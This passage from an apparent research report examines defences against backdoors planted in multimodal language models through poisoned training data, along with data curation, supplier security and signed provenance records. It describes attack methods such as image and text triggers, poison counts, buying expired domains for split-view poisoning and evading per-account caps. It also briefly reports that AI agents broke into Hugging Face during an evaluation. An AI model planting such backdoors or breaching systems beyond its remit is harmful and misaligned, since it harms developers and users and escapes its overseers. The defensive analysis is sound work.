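The other tests gave similar results, with remaining attack success rates of 33% to 60% for Otter on COCO, 31% to 58% for BLIP-2 on COCO, and 32% to 61% for OpenFlamingo on Flickr30k. Blended was always the hardest attack to suppress and InputAware the easiest. The InputAware result contradicts the paper's discussion, which names both attacks as difficult because a local disturbance works poorly against triggers that are spread out or vary from image to image. Trigger size doesn't explain the pattern either, because BadNets uses a local patch and was the second hardest to suppress in every test, harder than two attacks that alter the whole image.

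The caption scores for the poisoned models are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues say they measured caption quality on clean images, but they also attribute a near-zero BadNets score to the presence of the trigger. If the images were clean, the undefended BadNets model could hardly caption anything, and its developer would notice at once. If the images had triggers, the score adds little to the attack success rate. Fang and colleagues call the defended model's BadNets score of 45.5 close to normal, but it is about half of the 89.4 that the same method reaches without poison.

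To see which parts of the method mattered, Fang and colleagues added the terms one at a time against BadNets on COCO. Attack success in this test was 98.1% with no defence, 65.6% with the feature-consistency term, 53.7% with the output-difference term added, and 48.7% with all three. The feature-consistency term accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction in this sequence, although Fang and colleagues describe the output-difference term as the core of the method, partly because raising its weight had the most direct effect on attack success. They didn't test the output-difference term alone. They also didn't test ordinary training on disturbed images without the new terms, so some of the benefit could come from the disturbed images themselves.

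They also compared the method with three older defences against BadNets on Flickr30k. Their method left an attack success rate of 53.0%. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean inputs rarely activate, left 71.3%. Entropy filtering left 79.6%, and STRIP, which disturbs inputs and looks for suspiciously stable outputs, left 88.5%. The papers they cite for these baselines date from 2018 and 2019, before models of this kind existed.

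*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) presents a more recent training-time defence, RobustIT, which varies parts of the trigger across training samples and suppresses adapter weights that respond abnormally sharply. It reports near-zero success rates for seven attacks on the same two photo collections, with less than 15% training overhead. Fang and colleagues cite this work but didn't include it in their comparison, so their results can't show that their method is the best available.

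### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For BadNets on OpenFlamingo, the success rate of a single attempt, s, is 0.487. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.513³, or about 86%, in three attempts and about 96% in five. In three attempts, the probability is about 61% for InputAware, which the defence handles best, and about 93% for Blended. Halving the success rate of a single attempt gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one bad output.

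Independence is a strong assumption, though. The 48.7% is an average over many test images, and the trigger may work every time on some and never on others. In that case, the chance of success would stay at 48.7% however many times the attacker resubmitted the same image. Submitting three unrelated images would bring it closer to 86%. An attacker who had learned which images work could succeed on the first attempt almost every time. The operator can also reduce the attacker's chances by limiting attempts or investigating an account that keeps sending odd images.

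### Limits of the evidence

All three models date from 2023, and newer multimodal models may learn backdoors or respond to the added terms differently. Both test sets involve captioning, so the results don't cover cases where users ask specific questions about a picture.

Fang and colleagues planted only one target word, "banana". Searching outputs for that word is easy to automate, but as they acknowledge, it misses outputs that express the attacker's meaning in other words. They didn't test planted refusals or compliance with harmful requests.

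Fang and colleagues also tested only one poison rate, 5%, although they claim that the method works at very low rates, even with a single poisoned sample. An attacker who knew about the defence might also design a poison to get around it. Fang and colleagues tried no attacks of this kind, though Zhang and colleagues did try them on CleanSight.

The defence disturbs only images, so a text trigger remains intact in both views and the feature-consistency term does not train the model to ignore it. The output-difference term might still penalise the resulting fixed answer, but the tests included no text-only trigger. DualKey, the only attack tested that could involve text, also needs an image trigger. This gap in testing matters because text triggers needed less poison than small image patches in the *BackdoorVLM* experiments.

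### Checking inputs in use

Two methods presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 work when someone queries the model and don't change training. In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same clue as CleanSight, the attention that a trigger draws, which they found was strongest in the later layers. PurMM groups the pieces of an image by how much attention they receive and treats the group with the most as suspect. Within that group, it sets to zero the pieces in or next to areas that also stood out in the later half of the layers, then has the model answer again.

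The main tests used a small black square as the trigger and a 10% poison rate. For LLaVA on science questions, attack success fell from 99.55% to 0.84% after cleaning, and the model then answered 83.94% of the triggered questions correctly. PurMM was less effective on InternVL, where it left attack success rates of 8.53% on the science questions, 27.30% on Flickr30k captions and 31.52% on questions about diagrams.

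PurMM removes the pieces of every image that the model attends to most, whether or not the image contains a trigger. That probably explains why InternVL's accuracy on clean science questions fell from 97.92% to 90.33%. Jiang and colleagues also scattered two or three triggers across an image to divide the model's attention, and the attack success rate stayed below 4%. But each trigger they tested covered only a small area. PurMM would have no small region to remove if the trigger were a faint pattern over the whole image, which was the hardest case for Fang and colleagues' method.

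In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) alter the question instead of the image. Their method, Trap on Text, replaces every token of the question with a random one and queries the model again. A clean model should change its answer and become less confident, whereas a model responding to an image trigger tends to repeat its planted answer with the same confidence.

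The method first checks whether the two answers, a and a′, share a sufficiently long phrase. If they do, it calculates

gap = |H(a) − H(a′)|

where H is the average entropy over an answer's tokens. It flags the input as triggered if the gap is below a set threshold. Rong and colleagues tested this on LLaVA and InternVL with two sets of questions, using both a local patch and a whole-image pattern. At a 10% poison rate, at most 0.30% of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's answer, and accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. When the attacker varied the wording of the planted refusal, 3.78% got through with the patch and 4.54% with the pattern.

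These results are much better than those of the training-time method, but the test favoured Trap on Text. The planted answer was a refusal that ignored the question, which is what the method detects. If a backdoor only replaced one object with another, the answer would still depend on the question and the backdoor might go undetected. Captioning could cause false alarms, because a model may describe a picture correctly even when the request is nonsense, and Rong and colleagues tested only question answering. The method also needs a second answer to every query and access to token probabilities, though not to the model's weights.

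The figures can't be used to rank the three methods, because the models, tasks, planted answers and poison rates differ. The two AAAI papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent evidence for inference-time defences.

### Replacing answers and restoring weights

*BYORn* (Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues, 2026) acts during fine-tuning and examines the answers in the training data. It relies on the observation that a planted answer often makes little sense for its image and question. The method uses a pretrained model to identify such answers and replaces them with answers the model generates itself. The trigger may stay in the training image, but it no longer accompanies the attacker's answer.

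The team reports a better balance between reducing attack success and preserving ordinary performance than earlier defences achieved, including against attacks designed to evade the method. The approach is close to curation, since it edits suspicious samples before the model trains on them. It depends on the poisoned answer looking wrong, so a false but plausible answer could pass. A correct specialist answer could also look implausible to a general model. If a developer is fine-tuning on medical images, replacing such answers could remove the knowledge the data was meant to supply.

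Another option is to repair the model after training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, found that the connector of a backdoored model is unusually sensitive to small disturbances. Their method returns the connector's most sensitive channels to their values from before fine-tuning. They report attack success near zero across several tasks, with no extra computation per query.

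### The work left for data controls

Developers can't count on any of these defences to stop every attack, and the inference-time methods leave the backdoor in the model. Developers therefore still need to keep poisoned samples out of the training data, for example by filtering it with TraceGuard.

Partial filtering may make the remaining attacks harder to detect. At a 10% poison rate, Trap on Text stopped every BadNets attack on LLaVA's science questions, but at 1% it let 4.77% through, possibly because a model trained on less poison learns the planted answer less rigidly. That rate is still low, and the comparison covers only one model and one set of questions. But a developer using both a filter and an inference-time check should test the check on models trained on filtered data, not only on heavily poisoned ones.

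Some defences also need model weights that the developer can trust. BYORn uses a pretrained model to judge answers, and Liu and colleagues' repair needs the original connector weights. If an attacker has altered either, the defence may preserve the backdoor, so the developer should first check the files' hashes against the official releases.

Data records also help when an inference-time check catches an attack. The flagged image may reveal the trigger, and the developer can then search the training data for other images that contain it. With provenance records, the developer can trace those images to the account or supplier that sent them and find everything else from the same source.

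## Curating and buying instruction data

Developers get most of their fine-tuning examples by merging public datasets or by paying companies whose workers write and label new ones. Examples from both sources go through a lot of checking, but mostly for ordinary mistakes rather than poisoning.

### How the FineVision team built its collection

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of training data for multimodal models. Researchers from Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets), the Technical University of Munich and Stanford built it by merging more than 200 public datasets into 185 subsets, which contain 24.3 million samples and 17.3 million images. They took the data from wherever its creators had released it, including dataset hubs, code repositories, project websites and shared folders on personal cloud storage.

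The datasets came in many formats. For each one, the team used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse the structure, plan a conversion into questions and answers, and write a script to carry it out. A person reviewed every script, examined a trial run and read a random sample of the output to check that the conversion had used all the original annotations and that the format was right.

Software then discarded unreadable images, stripped control characters from the text and removed empty answers. To find near-duplicates, the team used a copy-detection model that turns each image into a list of numbers, and flagged pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. People inspected overlapping subsets and merged some of them, such as three online variants of the diagram dataset AI2D. Using the same method, the team found that 1.02% of the images also appear in common benchmarks. The team measured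 the effect of removing these images but left them in the release.

Finally, two open Qwen models rated every question-and-answer turn from 1 to 5 on four scales: formatting, the answer's relevance to the question, how much the question depends on the image, and how well the image suits the question.

The paper describes no step for detecting poisoned data, though some steps could catch it by accident. For example, a refusal to help in answer to "What colour is the kettle?" should get a low relevance score. But models trained on score-filtered data generally did no better, so the team released the low-scoring turns along with the rest, and later users would have to filter them out themselves.

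None of the ratings compares the answer with the image, which is a larger gap. The relevance prompt contains only the question and the answer, and the image suitability prompt contains only the image and the question. An answer that calls a red kettle blue could therefore get full marks on all four scales. The paper's introduction mentions validating image-text alignment, but the only checks it then describes that could do this are the ratings and the human spot-checks.

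The duplicate search could also expose tampering. If two copies of a dataset have the same images but different answers, someone has probably changed one of them. The paper describes merging such copies but not comparing their answers. The search also covers only images, so it misses the text-only samples, which number about 8.4 million and make up roughly a third of FineVision. The *Under the Skin* experiments showed that text-only data can plant a backdoor in a multimodal model.

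The remaining check is people reading random samples, but the paper doesn't say how many they read. If 250 of the 157,710 samples in one subset were poisoned, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one, and would need to read about 1,900 for a 95% chance. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned sample, which is hard if the trigger is faint and the answer is plausible.

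The FineVision team wanted a clean and varied training collection, and small models trained on it scored 5 to 14 percentage points higher on average than those trained on three earlier collections. The paper lists stronger audits of licensing, privacy and bias as future work, but not checks for poisoning.

### One answer's route into the collection

LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a subset of FineVision, shows how checks can get lost between teams. Its images come from COCO, the older photograph collection that Fang and colleagues used in their tests. In 2023, the LLaVA team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate questions and answers for about 118,000 of these photographs. The FineVision team later converted the samples and merged them with the rest of its dataset.

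COCO's compilers could check their photographs and labels, but not GPT-4's answers, which did not exist yet. The LLaVA team was in the best position to check those answers, and nobody after them in this chain was clearly responsible for doing so. FineVision's reviewers checked whether the conversion had carried the answers over faithfully, but a faithful conversion also preserves poisoned answers. A developer who downloads the finished collection learns that people reviewed every subset, and could easily assume that they had checked whether the answers were true.

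Hugging Face's *Autoresearch for data*, a follow-up project, adds more steps to the data supply chain. An AI agent looks for better mixtures of FineVision's subsets, and it can also import outside datasets and have another model annotate images. If nobody reviews what the agent imports, even the limited human checks in the original process disappear.

Answers written by a model create another problem, because the developer of the new dataset usually doesn't know what that model was trained on. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance research on language models, describes this as a second layer of uncertainty about sources. The survey excludes data security from its scope, so it doesn't consider whether someone might exploit this uncertainty.

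FineVision's metadata preserves each sample's original source where that information is available, so a developer who learned that LLaVA-Instruct was poisoned could remove the whole subset. Finding everything derived from a tampered copy of COCO would be harder, because four other subsets, with about 231,000 samples in total, have COCO in their names and each came through a different team.

Some subsets have a shorter history but depend on a single uploader. The paper cites several only by an account name, including a set of 552,340 formula images that makes up 2.3% of the collection. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with this set, but whoever controls such an account can place thousands of times more samples in the collection than the 50 to 90 used to plant backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo.

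### Missing records across public datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has measured how often public datasets lose their documentation. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), Longpre, Singh and colleagues audited 3,916 datasets from 1990 to 2024. Domain experts traced each dataset through repositories, websites and papers to its original sources, then compared its licence with those sources' terms.

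| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets audited | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets with no documented licence or intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content with a restricted source but a permissive or missing licence | 79% | 55% | 65% |

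Of the last three rows, the licence row counts datasets, while the two content rows count tokens of text or hours of recording. Despite the different units, most of the content carries a restriction that its dataset's own licence doesn't mention. Longpre and colleagues attribute the mismatches to people repeatedly repackaging and relicensing datasets without passing on the documentation.

The audit matters here because a licence is among the simplest facts to record about a dataset, and people often have a legal reason to record it. If repackaging loses the licence, it probably also loses finer details such as who wrote an answer or when an image last changed. A missing licence doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned. Longpre and colleagues didn't audit image datasets, so their percentages can't be applied directly to collections like FineVision.

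Among the synthetic text datasets in the audit, the most common generator was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%. If one version of ChatGPT turned out to be compromised, users of those datasets couldn't tell whether their data included its output.

### Security incidents at paid suppliers

A developer who buys data can question the supplier and enforce a contract, but the data may still come from the open web. Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, recruits freelancers through a platform called Outlier. Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that these workers browse public Instagram and Facebook profiles for images to label. Seven of the ten workers the Guardian interviewed called this routine. Anyone who can post a picture publicly could therefore get it into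 data that a developer has paid for.

Suppliers have also had security failures. In spring 2026, Mercor, which recruits professionals to write training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed that attackers had breached its systems. According to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the attackers got in through malicious code inserted into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Security researchers said the code was meant to harvest login credentials. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, but Mercor hasn't confirmed the amount or that the published samples are genuine.

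The confirmed facts about the Mercor breach all concern data theft. The PYMNTS article *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) counts at least seven class actions by 23 April 2026 over exposed interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor disputes the claims. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* says the attack "could have compromised data integrity", but gives no evidence that anyone altered training data. Meta's pause was still sensible, because stolen credentials may let an intruder change files as well as copy them.

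Scale AI's case came closer to tampering because outsiders could edit some of its project documents. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* summarises a Business Insider investigation that found 85 Google Docs open to anyone with the link, containing instructions, training data and other project material for major clients. Nobody has reported malicious edits, but the risk was serious because a single altered instruction could affect the work of everyone who followed it. Scale said it would investigate, and it stopped its users from sharing documents publicly.

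A theft can also make later poisoning easier. An intruder who has copied a supplier's project instructions knows what normal work looks like, and one who has copied the answers to its quality tests knows how to pass them. After a breach, a supplier should replace those tests even if no training data has changed.

### Checks on contributors

Suppliers usually begin by vetting workers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI models, follows a worker through Mercor's hiring process. An AI interviewed her by video, and the job offer required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Scale told Reuters that it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

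Vetting ties an account to a real person, which makes it harder for that person to return under a new name, but it reveals little about what they intend to do. It also reduces workers' privacy. The campaign group noyb has filed complaints in four European countries, alleging that Scale illegally monitors more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale says the claims are unfounded and that workers consent to its practices.

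Duplicate labelling checks the answers themselves by having two people answer each item independently and a third settle any disagreement. If an attacker controls 1% of the accounts and the supplier assigns 100,000 items at random, the attacker would answer about 1,000 items with one worker per item, but would supply both answers on only about 10 with two. The method works best for short factual answers, because two honest workers will rarely write the same long one. It also doubles the cost of labelling, which matters when each task takes several hours, as on the Mercor project.

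A seeded test item is one whose correct answer the supplier already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. If 2% of items are seeded and a worker gives poisoned answers on 100 items without knowing which are which, the chance that at least one of them is seeded is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This makes seeding a strong check for labelling work, but on the Mercor project workers wrote both the questions and the ideal answers, so there were no items to seed. In that case, the supplier depends on reviewers later in the process.

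Developers can also quarantine new sources, keeping their data out of training until they have examined it more closely than usual. Quarantine leaves time for problems to come to light, but it doesn't detect them by itself. A client that held every Mercor delivery for a month would not yet have trained on the latest ones when Mercor announced its breach. Suppliers often work to much shorter schedules. One of the Mercor worker's offers came on a Sunday evening, with a request to join an onboarding call 45 minutes after signing.

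### A cap on each contributor

The most direct way to limit a dishonest worker is to cap how many samples any one account can add. If the dataset has N samples, the cap is a share c of the dataset, and an attack needs b poisoned samples, the attacker needs

accounts = b / (c · N), rounded up.

If each account can contribute at most 0.1% of a 100,000-sample dataset, one account can place 100 samples, so an attacker who needs 250 poisoned samples must control three accounts. The figure of 250 comes from the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The table also includes figures of 90, from their GPT-3.5-turbo tests, and 1,000, from the image-patch attack on LLaVA in *BackdoorVLM*.

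| Training samples | Limit per account at 0.1% | Accounts needed for 90 poisoned samples | For 250 | For 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A percentage cap therefore gets weaker as the dataset grows, and a fixed cap works better. If each account can add only 10 samples, an attacker needs 25 accounts to place 250, whatever the size of the dataset.

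The drawback of a low limit is that the developer also needs more honest workers. At 10 samples each, a dataset of 100,000 needs 10,000 contributors. Outlier might be able to supply that many for short tasks. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so one such project would occupy a third of them, each for only 10 tasks. A developer could reasonably set a higher limit for long-standing contributors whose earlier work has passed duplicate labelling, and keep the low limit for newcomers.

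An attacker can get around a cap by using fake identities. Twenty-five accounts would be about 0.003% of Outlier's freelancers, too few to stand out by number alone, so how well the cap works depends on how hard it is to open another account. If vetting stops 90% of fake applicants, an attacker needs about 250 applications to get 25 accounts, and someone might notice that many. But this assumes that each application passes or fails independently, and an attacker who finds a forgery method that works can probably repeat it.

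The Mercor breach could make such forgeries easier. Biometric Update reports that the stolen material appears to include identity documents and workers' face and voice data, which a fraudster would need to pass a video interview as someone else. In response, suppliers can apply the cap to groups of accounts that share a payment method, device or recruiter, although this will sometimes penalise honest people, such as flatmates who share a computer. Duplicate labelling with random assignment is less vulnerable to fake identities, because even an attacker with many accounts will seldom control both answers to the same item.

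Capping the size of each subset is hardly workable for merged public collections. Limiting each of FineVision's 185 subsets to 0.1% of the current total, or 24,300 samples, would shrink the collection by more than four-fifths. Even then, 250 poisoned samples would take up only about 1% of a subset at the cap.

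## Hashes and signed records of training data

Vetting contributors and reviewing their work can't catch a change that someone makes later. Image datasets are especially exposed because many are only lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the pictures from the original sites and may get a different picture from the one the curator saw. Curators can make these changes detectable by recording a hash of every image, and developers can protect the later steps with signatures and logs.

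### Expired web addresses

Dataset publishers release lists of image web addresses instead of the images themselves partly because of storage costs. The five billion images that LAION-5B lists would take up several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy concerns can also stop a publisher from copying the images. But the holder of a domain name, such as example.com, only leases it. If the holder stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different image at the old address.

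Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning and measured how exposed ten datasets were to it. They looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000, buying the domains with the most images per dollar first.

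The table gives the minimum share they found for each dataset. The number of images is that share multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Size (millions) | Share buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of images | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.01% | 230,000 | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.02% | 450,000 | Added after the study |
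| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.02% | 250,000 | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 0.10% | 750,000 | No |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.05% | 200,000 | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 0.12% | 14,000 | Added after the study |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 0.08% | 2,600 | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 0.17% | 4,400 | No |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 0.61% | 600 | Yes |
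| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 0.32% | 190 | Yes |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of any of these datasets for at most $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. A developer who fine-tunes on a random 100,000 entries from LAION-400M would receive about 10 of them, which is probably too few to plant a backdoor. The danger is greater in pretraining, which uses far more images, and when the developer's selection happens to favour the attacker's pages.

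An attacker who buys a domain can change the picture but not its caption, which stays fixed in the published list. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues chose entries whose captions already suited the attack and swapped the images in their own copy of LAION-400M. They then trained a CLIP-style model, which learns to match pictures with captions and often serves as the image encoder in a multimodal model. With 1,000 swapped images, or 0.00025% of the data, the model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. Planting a refusal by swapping images alone would be harder, because the dataset's text would already have to contain suitable refusals.

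The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the domain, so Carlini and colleagues also measured how often people download the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned a "not found" error to every request and logged who sent it. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on their domains and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for those addresses. CC-3M had at least 29 downloads a month. Across the ten datasets, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

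They found no sign that anyone had done so. In CC-3M, they looked for domains with more than 10 images where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one, and its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found millions of domains with changed images, but nothing malicious among the few thousand they inspected.

### Hash checks and harmless changes

The curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of each image x:

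h = H(x)

The user's software computes H(x′) for the downloaded image x′ and discards the image unless H(x′) = h. Finding a different file with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so an attacker who controls the domain can't get a substitute past the check.

Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, Carlini and colleagues found only one that verified them. After they warned the publishers, the publishers added SHA-256 hashes to six of the ten datasets. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

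Publishing cryptographic hashes did not become standard practice. A later version of the paper lists three datasets released after the first version, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, none of which has them. LAION once released hashes of its image URLs and captions, but these don't protect the images themselves. If the publisher of a fine-tuning dataset hashes only the images, someone could rewrite the answers without changing any hash. The hash should cover the image, question and answer together.

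A hash check also rejects harmless changes. If a website resizes a photograph or saves it in another format, the file's bytes change and the hash no longer matches, even if the picture looks the same. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M images downloaded in 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of which were probably harmless.

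COYO-700M uses perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same after small visual changes. Checking images against these hashes would avoid rejecting many resized photographs, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

For fine-tuning, a developer can often avoid the problem by downloading the images once, inspecting them and training only from the stored copy. Even FineVision, with 17.3 million images, is far smaller than LAION-5B. The developer can hash the stored files and record any resizing it does. It still has to check the first download, and copyright or privacy restrictions may limit what it can keep.

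The hashes also need protection, because an intruder who can alter files on a host may be able to alter hashes stored beside them. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that July. Carlini and colleagues keep a separate backup of hashes in Google's cloud storage for the datasets where they have original or nearly original images.

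### Advice from security agencies

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It cites the split-view attack, including its $60 price, and makes ten general recommendations for organisations that use AI.

The first three of the ten practices matter most for poisoning. Organisations should get data from reliable sources and track its origin, verify that it has not changed in storage or transit, and have people sign their revisions to it. The other seven cover trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy-preserving techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

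For provenance, the agencies recommend a signed database with an append-only ledger, a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. If an employee changes an answer from "red" to "blue", the ledger keeps both versions. Lasting changes to an image, such as cropping or resizing, should also produce a new entry describing the change. An investigator can then find the version in which a suspicious pattern first appeared.

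To sign a file digitally, the signer applies a private key to the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, while a signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file. The agencies advise organisations to sign the original data, to have each person who revises it sign the new version, and to use signature methods that would resist quantum computers.

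The agencies also say that the developer should check the database's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. This could catch an insider who altered the data after its last review, unless the insider could also sign the altered version.

The advice on certification is weaker. The agencies suggest that buyers ask suppliers for a formal statement that their data is free from known compromised material. A supplier that has never looked for poison can honestly sign it. Elsewhere, the agencies say suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide test results, which would give the buyer much more information. A useful certificate would include a filter's recall and false-positive rate, and the attacks used to measure them.

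Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples achieves little. This casts doubt on guidance that the NSA and its partners published five months earlier, which recommends doing so.

### The later guidance from eight countries

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. In March 2026, it issued a revised version with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the list of changes in the Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the main additions concern risk management, quarantine for outside data and performance tests for models.

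Under the quarantine advice, an organisation stores outside data on isolated systems, scans it automatically for problems including malicious content and poisoning, and moves it to internal systems only after it passes. The agencies don't say how well a scanner should perform, so an organisation could follow the advice with a scanner that misses most poisoned data.

Under the guidance, buyers' contracts should also require suppliers to report security incidents, and buyers should consider asking for audit rights and a clear division of responsibilities. Such terms would have helped Mercor's clients, who needed to know quickly which of their data the intruders could have reached. The agencies also recommend a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved, so that it knows which version to return to if a newer one turns out to be compromised.

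Organisations should also require their suppliers to provide an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system, including its datasets, base model and software. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes that the list identify datasets by cryptographic references and describe how developers transformed them, without including the data itself. A hospital could identify the exact scans behind a model without publishing them. If one dataset later proved to be poisoned, anyone holding the AIBOMs could search them for models that used it.

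The agencies write that joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. If they mean the May 2025 guidance, they overstate it. The guidance calls poisoning a viable threat and explains how it could happen, but it doesn't document an incident.

### Signs of uptake

Both sets of guidance are voluntary. The clearest example of adopting a measure they recommend is the addition of hashes to six datasets, which happened before either document appeared. Most of the evidence on signatures and AIBOMs concerns whether organisations could adopt them, or whether people use similar tools elsewhere.

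Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. Every AIBOM contained the required fields, but these cover only the file's basic structure and the model's identity. Information about limitations and responsible use was often missing. Because the researchers generated the AIBOMs themselves, their results show how much information is available rather than how many publishers provide AIBOMs.

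Information about training data is particularly scarce, and a tool can't trace a model to its data if the publisher never named the data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% listed a training dataset in their metadata and 29.6% listed a base model. Only 7.7% had received even one "like", so many may be tests or abandoned copies, and widely used models may have better records.

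Companies may hold more information internally than they publish. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a 2024 test of its format at a large multinational software company. The format covered everything on the company's internal checklists for developers, but software could automatically fill in only 40% of the fields for models from other companies. The test shows that the format suited one company's needs, but it doesn't show whether the company adopted it.

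Signing seems to be uncommon where it is optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that Hugging Face supported signed changes but had no stated policy on them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found low use of signatures on GitHub between 2020 and 2024, even in popular projects, with security projects using them most. If professional programmers seldom sign their code, data annotators are unlikely to sign their work unless the software does it for them.

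*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reported that a common framework for data provenance, including its machine-readable formats, was also still being developed. Until suppliers share a format, a developer who buys from five of them may have to convert five kinds of record, and can lose information in each conversion.

### Signatures and logs in Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that creates signed records automatically. The Intel researchers designed it for cases where one company owns the data or model and another runs the computation. The owner may worry that the second company, or an intruder in its systems, will alter the data or skip part of the work.

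A program called the attestation client runs alongside the training software. It hashes every dataset and model that enters a step, records what the step does, and hashes the output. The work takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates its contents from other software and can produce evidence of which code is running. When the step ends, the client signs the record with a key generated inside that environment, so signing doesn't depend on an employee, who might forget or lie.

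Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. If R₁ describes how a company cleaned a dataset and R₂ describes training on it, then

R₂ contains H(R₁)

Anyone who later edits R₁ changes its hash, so the hash stored in R₂ no longer matches. To hide the edit, they would have to replace R₂ and every later record, which requires the signing keys.

The client sends its records to a transparency log, an append-only log that outside parties can check. The prototype extends the log used by Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software. The log organises its entries in a Merkle tree, built by hashing each entry and then repeatedly hashing neighbouring pairs of hashes together until one top hash remains. Changing any entry changes the top hash, so someone who kept an earlier top hash can detect an attempt to rewrite the log's history.

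Before a new step uses a dataset or model, a verification service checks it in three stages:

1. It confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the file matches a known good hash.
2. It checks the evidence from the trusted execution environment to see whether the expected software ran.
3. It follows the linked records back through earlier steps, as far as the verifier's policy requires.

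Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system while fine-tuning two text models, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The system added less than 8% to training time in every test. Storing earlier results and checking items in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

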